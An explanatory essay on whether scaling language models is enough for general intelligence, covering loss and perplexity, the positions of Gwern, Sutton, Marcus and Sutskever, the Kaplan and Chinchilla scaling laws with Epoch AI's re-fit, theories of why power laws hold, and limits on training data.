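# Whether scaling large models is enough for intelligence, or whether something structural is also needed

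## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence, scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data or its computation while keeping the method largely the same. Since 2020 it has been the main way developers improve AI models. Some researchers expect further scaling to produce general intelligence, meaning a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Others think that will require a structural change, such as a change to the network's design, the task it trains on, its memory or its way of learning.

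Part of this disagreement is about what words mean. People use "scaling is enough" for at least three different claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. Telling them apart takes some background on what a language model is and what improves when it grows.

### Language models and how developers measure them

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, according to the independent writer Gwern Branwen in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The arrangement of a network's steps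 is called its architecture. Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly, with the sole objective of making the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers then adapt the model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, described the simple version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards solving a problem, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step that led there. Many of those steps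 are a chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes.

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text is "Water freezes at zero", with each word as one token, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

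| Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| freezes | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| zero | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average is 4.61 ÷ 4, or about 1.15. Half of the 4.61 total comes from one hard word. Raising *e* to the power of the average gives the perplexity, about 3.16, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore the logarithm of the perplexity. Some papers use base 2 and give the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 3.32 bits but 2.30 in natural units. Two published losses can be compared only if they use the same base, the same test text and the same way of splitting it into tokens.

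Large differences in ability can look small when measured by loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, all on the company's own code. If those are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He also concedes that loss doesn't capture every gain in ability, since writing out a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without changing its loss.

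### Three claims under one slogan

The slogan was "scale is all you need", and believers could buy it on a T-shirt, as the scientist and longtime critic Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls. Three claims have gone by it:

- Pure scaling: keep the same architecture and objective, make everything larger, and general intelligence will follow.
- The recipe claim: today's general recipe (a large network, pretrained on human data and then refined with reinforcement learning) will get there, given ordinary improvements in algorithms, data and hardware.
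- The general-methods claim: in the long run, methods that turn more computation into better results beat methods into which people have built their own knowledge.

The general-methods claim is the oldest of these and comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton generalises from the history of the field and does not discuss language models. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers first tried to write human expertise into their programs, which helped for a while and then stalled. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern two decades later, through search combined with learning from self-play. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a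 method that looks wasteful at the start of a project looks sensible a few years later. Search and learning seem able to use any amount of computation, so he argues that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" by which a system can make its own discoveries.

Sutton's lesson is about which structure to build in. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, so his four histories don't show that structure is useless. They are also hand-picked, so they don't establish a general law.

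Gwern's essay, written in response to GPT-3, is the classic statement of pure scaling. The "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay's evidence was GPT-3, which used an old design and plain next-token prediction, yet could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

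Gwern explains this by treating a large network as a collection of smaller candidate solutions, some of which memorise the data. With little data, memorising prevails because a table of sums is easier to learn than addition. But the internet contains too many sums to store, so with enough data and training, the simplest accurate solution is to learn arithmetic itself.

The same essay describes what a model learns as its loss falls. A program guessing characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Knowing letter frequencies reduces that to about 5, and learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Human readers manage around 0.7, and the remaining gap between a model and human readers consists of the difficult things, such as keeping track of who is still alive in the story or knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Such errors barely affect the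 average. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. The essay argues that perfect prediction would require real understanding, and that the last small gains matter most.

Gwern also gave reasons to doubt it. An ideal predictor must understand, but any model we can afford to train might fall far short of ideal. The necessary text might not exist, or the architecture might stop improving early. Gwern thought GPT-3 had resolved these doubts, though the evidence at the time was a loss curve that had not yet flattened and a few surprising abilities.

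Many people who sound like believers in pure scaling actually hold the recipe claim. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, gave a 70% chance of reaching general intelligence by 2040 through scaling combined with algorithmic progress and better hardware. The AI publication Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said existing techniques might reach general intelligence "with some innovation", and has put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

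Sutton's own position shows most clearly that these claims are separate, because he accepts the general-methods claim but rejects pure scaling and most of the recipe. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he disagreed with the many people who cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building bigger language models. He said that language models use massive computation but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, which is limited to what the internet contains. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them the next example of the bitter lesson. Patel objected that a pretrained model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always been possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it.

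Confusing the claims affects how people read evidence. A February 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib took Sutton to be recommending larger models and counted the continuing need for clever algorithms against him. A reader replied that better general learning algorithms don't refute his view. Opinion surveys have the same problem. TechSpot reported that 76% of 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to yield general intelligence. The survey's phrase was "scaling up current AI approaches", which some respondents could have taken to mean pure scaling and others the whole recipe. The survey also dates from March 2025, before the advances in mathematics that Pachocki describes.

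### Marcus in 2022, Sutskever in 2025

Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that the published scaling curves measured how well models predict words, which he distinguished from "genuine comprehension". He also argued that the curves were observations, not laws of nature, and that the trend might stop at any time, as Moore's law (the long trend towards denser computer chips) arguably had. He thought progress might already be slowing, citing research in which larger models improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

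Marcus's remedy was a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, which applies rules to variables as ordinary software does. A program that computes *x* = *y* + 2 gives the right answer for every *y*, including values it has never been given, whereas a network that learns from examples may be reliable only near those examples. Marcus cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He and Sutton both reject pure scaling, but their positions are almost opposite, since Marcus wants more designed structure in the system and Sutton wants less human input.

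Much of the evidence in Marcus's 2022 essay has aged badly. It cites GPT-3 output in which a drink of cranberry juice with a little grape juice is fatal, and reasoning is among the abilities that have improved most since then. Whether the argument has aged as badly depends on what it was meant to show. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) he credited much of the recent progress to symbolic tools around the models, such as code interpreters. Some evidence supports this narrower reading. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the gains of that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning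 models. Pretraining then began to improve again in 2026. But the 2022 essay also called deep learning "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would take, and that broader forecast looks much weaker now.

Sutskever's doubts carried a different weight because few people had done more to make scaling happen. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In his account, companies loved pretraining because it was a low-risk way to invest: they could put more compute and data into a network of a certain size and get better results. But the data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

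Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and the models resemble the first. Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever softened his main claim. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports him as saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. This position rejects pure scaling but is compatible with the large gains that followed in 2026.

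### What counts as structural

Sutskever asked whether a whole new way of training models would count as scaling or just a better use of resources, and he rightly found the line ambiguous. A workable test is to call a change structural if more parameters, data or compute would not have produced the same result at an affordable price, with the architecture, objective, memory and way of learning held fixed. Otherwise, the change only saved resources.

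Some cases are easy to classify. Adding layers to a transformer is scaling. Letting a model keep learning from its work after release would be a structural change, since the parameters of today's models normally stay fixed after training. So would Marcus's hybrids, or the systems that Yann LeCun, David Silver and others are building to learn from video or from their own trials.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it involves both structural change and scaling. Introducing it was a structural change, since the objective went from matching human text to earning a reward. Using ten times as much compute on it afterwards is scaling. Anyone who says that "scaling" produced the reasoning models therefore has to specify what was scaled. It is also debatable whether the transformer was a necessary structural change. Gwern suspects that the older recurrent networks, which read text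 one step at a time, would also have worked with more compute, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency.

### Capability, understanding, orientation and coherence

Capability is what people can get a model to do, measured by its results on tasks. Understanding here means having an internal model of a subject that supports correct answers in new situations as well as familiar ones. Capability is evidence of understanding, but weak evidence when the test resembles the training data, as Sutskever's comparison of two students illustrates. Sutton's definition is stricter. For him, understanding the world means predicting what will happen if one acts, and a language model predicts only what a person would say. A model could pass every written exam and still fail that standard. Gwern leans the other way, asking on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted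 text as well as a person in every case.

Two further properties matter because a more capable model is not always more useful. One is orientation, meaning what a model's training and instructions aim it at and how well that matches what people want. The term is not standard, and it covers what researchers more often call objectives and alignment. For example, pretraining aims a model at the likely continuation of a text. If people commonly write something false, the likely continuation is false too.

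Coherence is how far a model's answers and actions agree with one another and serve one aim. Sutskever described a lapse in coherence that can occur when a model writes code. The user points out a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. Told about the second, it apologises again and brings back the first. Each reply is competent on its own, but together they make no progress. A model can also be perfectly coherent while pursuing the wrong target.

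## How prediction error falls with model size, data and compute

Loss is the only quantity in this debate that researchers can forecast well. They train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a far larger model before training it. Marcus objected in 2022 that these curves are only observations and could stop holding at any time. The strength of that objection depends on how well the fits have held up and whether anyone can explain them.

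### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text, and varied the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When one input was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the scarce input cut the loss by the same percentage. For model size, their fit was

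L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store a vector for each token. The large constant depends on the token vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls. The formula gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion. Data and compute have their own exponents, from which the other columns here follow:

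| What grows | Exponent | Effect of a doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower | about a million times |

These returns are poor but steady. The trend held across six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from it at the upper end. The network's shape hardly affected the loss. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

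Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would train a model about five and a half times as large on not quite twice as many tokens. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since the exponent for data is higher than the one for size. But the data exponent describes models that are trained repeatedly on a limited text until they stop improving. The advice on compute came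 from a separate formula for models with plenty of fresh text, in which the extra error from short training shrinks very quickly as the number of training steps grows (with an exponent of 0.76). Stopping training early therefore seemed to add little error, and a larger model seemed a better use of the compute. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and for two years other developers trained bigger models on about the same amount of text.

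### The Chinchilla correction

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan's runs all followed a schedule of the same length. A model partway through such a run has not yet had its final, finer adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

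Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. They trained models of each size for several different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results. Every method indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so that doubling one means doubling the other. The formula is

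L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, in natural units.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor.
- A/N^α is the size penalty, the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the data penalty, the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

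The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind tested the advice by training a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Putting both models into the formula shows why Chinchilla should win:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
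| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data penalty | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Limited data added about five times as much to Gopher's prediction error as limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its error slightly, but its additional training data lowered it much more. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute by the 6ND estimate, but the error formula attributes only about 0.01 of the reduction in error to this.

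Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also improved the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and stored numbers more precisely, and it had only two large runs to compare. Still, the result shows that parameter count alone is a bad measure of scale.

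### Epoch AI's re-fit

Two years later, the research group Epoch AI checked the formula (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*). The group didn't have the original data, so it reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied a best ratio of around 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and DeepMind's other two methods supported about 20. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

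DeepMind made two mistakes. Its fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Epoch's constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and they bring the best ratio back to about 20.

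With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's advantage is 0.026, down from 0.057 with the published constants. Its two penalties are nearly equal, at 0.08 each, which is roughly what a well-divided compute budget should produce. The practical advice still holds, but the numbers behind it changed a lot. They remain uncertain because Epoch could reconstruct each loss only to within about 0.01.

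*Skaling* (2026) proposes a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effects of model size and data interact instead of simply adding up. Both versions explain more than 99% of the variation in one full set of training runs. But when the researchers fitted them to an L-shaped subset of the runs and predicted results far outside it, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times that of the new version. A formula that fits existing models almost perfectly may therefore still predict much larger ones poorly.

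### What a tenfold increase buys

The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and it is all that scaling can remove. With the best split of a budget C, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink in step. Minimising their sum while holding 6ND equal to C gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published constants make this exponent 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^(−0.154), or 70%, of the reducible loss and removes 30%. Epoch's constants give 34%. Starting from Chinchilla and using Epoch's constants, the formula predicts:

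| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.86 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and reduces the error by a smaller absolute amount. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on what the remaining errors are. If they include failures on the difficult inferences Gwern had in mind, a reduction of 0.02 could be very valuable.

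The floor E is supposed to represent the unpredictability of the text itself. A writer could often have continued in several reasonable ways, and no reader, however intelligent, could know which one was coming. A floor of 1.82 means that even an ideal predictor would have a perplexity of about 6.

But nobody has measured this floor. It is an estimate of where the fitted curve flattens, far beyond any model in the data. Epoch's re-fit raised the estimate by about 0.12, which is about half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor under the published constants. Kaplan and colleagues had no floor in their formula, although they knew that the loss would have to level off before reaching zero. The floor also depends on the collection of text and the set of tokens used, so OpenAI's losses of less than 1 on its own code don't contradict the estimate.

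### Why the loss follows a power law

Theorists have proposed several explanations for the power law but have not agreed on one. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (October 2025) described the reason for it as still unclear. The explanations differ on where scaling would stop.

#### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. Some quanta help to predict far more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

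Suppose the *k*th most useful piece helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. A model that has learned the first *n* pieces still makes errors on tokens that need a later one. Adding up the shares for all the later pieces gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/n^α. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to N, and the reducible loss follows a power law in N.

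This account explains how loss can fall smoothly while new abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. As they enlarged the network or its training data, the network learned individual subtasks abruptly, but its average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

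The evidence is weaker for real language. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions, treating each group as one skill. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. Their theory predicted 1.08, and they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Using Epoch's value for α would change the prediction to 1.35, which fits equally well, so the measurement is too imprecise to confirm much. Predictions for most tokens also improve gradually over several model sizes, and the researchers call their assumption that everything comes in discrete pieces "probably our riskiest".

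The theory also mispredicts how loss falls with data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), which is always lower than the size exponent. But the data exponent is higher than the size exponent in both Kaplan's fits and Epoch's. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that loss usually falls faster with training steps than the theory predicts.

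On this view, the gains from scaling shrink gradually. Each new skill takes as many parameters as the last but is useful less often. Eventually the remaining skills are so rare that the training text contains too few examples for the model to learn them, and adding parameters no longer helps.

#### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer a geometric explanation. They treat each context as a point on a surface with *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of independent ways contexts can differ that matter for the next token. A network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple approximation in each. Halving the regions' width takes 2^d times as many parameters. The error within a region grows with the square of its width, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as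 1/N^(4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

This theory explains why progress is slow but lasts so long, since a high dimension produces both. It also predicted the results well in tests where small networks learned to imitate other networks of known dimension, but it did poorly on language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-type models. Epoch's exponent, which comes from a fit that allows for a floor on the error, implies only about 12. The theory allows error to fall faster if the data has a simple structure, so these mismatches don't refute it, but they do mean that it can't predict the exponent for language.

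*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to dataset size. In Sharma and Kaplan's original theory, the range over which the power law holds grows exponentially with *d*, so language would be one of the last domains in which models stop improving. The power law would end when the model begins to overfit a limited dataset or reaches the limit set by randomness in the text. They also suggest that further progress might at some point require the model to resolve extra dimensions that it could previously ignore.

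#### Superposition

A language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, represented each of about 50,000 tokens as a vector with 1,600 dimensions. Only 1,600 such vectors can be at right angles to each other, so the rest must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference between overlapping vectors is an important cause of the scaling law. When many vectors share a space with *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is typically about 1/*m*, so doubling the model's width *m* halves the interference and the part of the loss it causes.

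They tested the idea in a small network with a setting that controls how much the vectors overlap. With little overlap, the network represented common features cleanly and ignored rare ones, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, which is essentially the skills account. With heavy overlap, the loss fell as roughly 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

Real models look like the heavy-overlap case. Across four families of open models, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91, and the Chinchilla models gave 0.88. Both are close to the 1 that this simple theory predicts. However, Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model mathematically, and they studied only how a model represents tokens. To explain the total loss, they have to assume that errors in processing those tokens shrink at a similar rate.

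Of these explanations, superposition gives the most definite point at which the power law should end. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Liu and colleagues expect the law to break down when a model's width equals its vocabulary size, because every token then has its own direction. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that width is about three times Gopher's. However, models also represent concepts that aren't single tokens, so interference might continue beyond that point. Liu and colleagues expect economics to limit scaling sooner. They suggest that "this kind of scaling is reaching its limits" because widening a model is inefficient, and note that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, which their theory does not cover.

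#### Longer and longer contexts

The most precise prediction so far concerns data and comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the fact that words far apart are only weakly related. In a small dataset, chance coincidences hide these relations. With more text, they become detectable, so the model can use words further back.

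Two measurable properties of the text then determine the exponent. One, β (unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula), describes how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. With D tokens of training text, a model can use context up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The other, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the usable context gets longer. The data exponent is γ/(2β), with no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in a collection of short stories and in Wikipedia articles, trained small transformers on the same text, and found that the predicted slopes closely matched the measured ones.

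Under this theory, improvement stalls when the usable distance reaches the longest context the model can take in. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns the patterns within the usable distance. The researchers expect shallow networks and simple word-sequence models to fail to do this, so the law depends on a suitable architecture as well as on the text.

#### Does the law come from the text?

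Several of these theories trace the power law to patterns already present in language. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) support that view in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. They derived a scaling law for a very simple model of limited width that predicts each token from the previous one, assuming Zipf-like token frequencies, and their curves closely match experiments on real text. But Liu and colleagues found that the frequencies hardly matter under heavy superposition. And in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), networks trained on random walks through graphs show a power law in the loss without an obvious one in the data.

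Several mechanisms may well operate at once. Marcus's objection is weaker than it was in 2022, since there are now plausible reasons for the curves to continue. But nearly all of these reasons hold only under certain conditions, including a continuing supply of new text.

### The limit on training data

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

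At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Under Epoch's version of the formula, the model's reducible loss would be 0.023, about 85% below Chinchilla's. This suggests that human writing could support most of the remaining improvement in predicting ordinary text, if someone could pay for the compute. However, this is a very long extrapolation, and much of the stock is poor text.

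A developer short of text can also use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much this helps by training models on the same total number of tokens but different amounts of unique text. Their law treats each further pass as worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) restates it, *U* unique tokens read *P* times are worth

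U × (1 − (1 − δ)^P) / δ

tokens of fresh text, where δ is the share of value lost with each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues found useful gains up to about 16 passes, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.06. On that basis, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes about 10.6 times, while even endless repetition is worth only 17 times. In practice it can be worse than useless. Some of their models trained for 44 passes had a loss that rose partway through, which the formula did not capture.

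The value of repetition depends on the training objective, though. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, did better than ordinary next-token models when unique text was scarce and compute was plentiful. One likely reason is that hiding different tokens on each pass creates a new prediction task from the same passage. If this advantage holds for the largest models, running out of text would strengthen the case for a structural change, because models trained with a different objective would learn more from the same data.

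Developers also create new text by paying specialists to write out solutions and using existing models to generate examples of skills that are rare on the web. Scaling laws from before this practice don't show how much such synthetic data helps, because it changes the mix of text as well as the amount. In the skills account, adding examples of a rare skill would move it up the list, so a smaller model could learn it. This could help substantially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the generated answers. It is less clear what would keep errors out of synthetic text on subjects where checking is difficult.

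Selecting data carefully can also help. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which pruning a dataset made the error fall faster than a power law. Besiroglu and colleagues mention evidence that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The amount of information in a token therefore varies, so a limit expressed in tokens is only approximate.

### Loss on a fixed kind of text

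All these laws predict the average error on a particular kind of text for a particular way of training. They extend to similar material. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their web-trained models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was slightly higher than on web text but fell in parallel with it. This result doesn't establish that models will improve at the same rate on problems that people rarely write about.

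An average can also hide declines on particular tasks. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Each subject has few questions, so chance may explain some of these differences, but no scaling law had predicted which subjects would improve.

The scaling laws also don't limit what a better method could achieve. A new architecture or better selection of text gives a new curve with new constants, so the losses OpenAI has published over several years, as its methods changed, don't lie on one curve. The same applies to reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Even reaching the floor E would mean only that a model predicted what people write as well as possible.

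## The methods that had to be in place before scaling worked

A scaling law describes training runs that succeed. In earlier neural networks, extra size often brought little improvement, and very deep networks often failed to train at all. Smooth scaling curves appeared only once researchers had five things: an objective worth pursuing without limit, suitable data, an architecture that stayed stable as it grew, an algorithm that could train it, and the engineering to run the training on thousands of chips. In that sense, scaling has always depended on structure. How far this supports the critics depends on what each condition contributes.

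### What fails without each condition

The objective must leave the model something to learn at every size. Next-token prediction does this because a model can minimise its loss only by predicting the true probabilities, which takes knowledge of whatever influences the text. Suppose a word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, and we treat everything else as a single alternative. A model that gives the word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a model that gives it 0.9 and 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5. With other objectives, there is little left to learn sooner. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can become almost perfect by using a few cues about ears and fur, and then it learns very little more from its errors.

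The data must contain patterns that range from very common to very rare, and the rare ones must recur often enough, in different wordings, for a model to learn them. A larger model gains nothing from random strings or from text simple enough for a small model to master. Web text happens to have the right range, though according to the skills account, a model trained on it learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before advanced mathematics.

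A network with one extremely wide hidden layer can in theory approximate almost any function, but it would need an impractical number of units because it cannot build complicated features out of simpler ones. A network with many layers can, but training it causes a numerical problem because the error signal has to pass backwards through every layer. If each of 100 layers weakens the signal by 10%, only 0.003% of it reaches the first layer, and if each strengthens it by 10%, it arrives almost 14,000 times too strong. Researchers solved this with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input, and with normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers.

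The training algorithm, or optimiser, sets how far each parameter moves at each step. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, applies one step size to all parameters. Adam, which Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their 2020 models, adapts the step size to each parameter's recent error signals. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent when they processed more than 128 examples per step. But they also cite later work in which careful tuning almost closed the gap between the two methods, so adaptive step sizes may be less necessary for scaling than practitioners long believed.

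Scaling also required engineering methods. According to an analysis of leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nobody can repeat a run like that to find the best settings, so developers need rules for carrying settings over from small models. Bugs can also become more serious as models grow. One type lets a trace of the next token leak into the model's input. A small model may never exploit the leak, but a large one can learn to read the answer from it, so its training loss falls sharply while it learns nothing useful.

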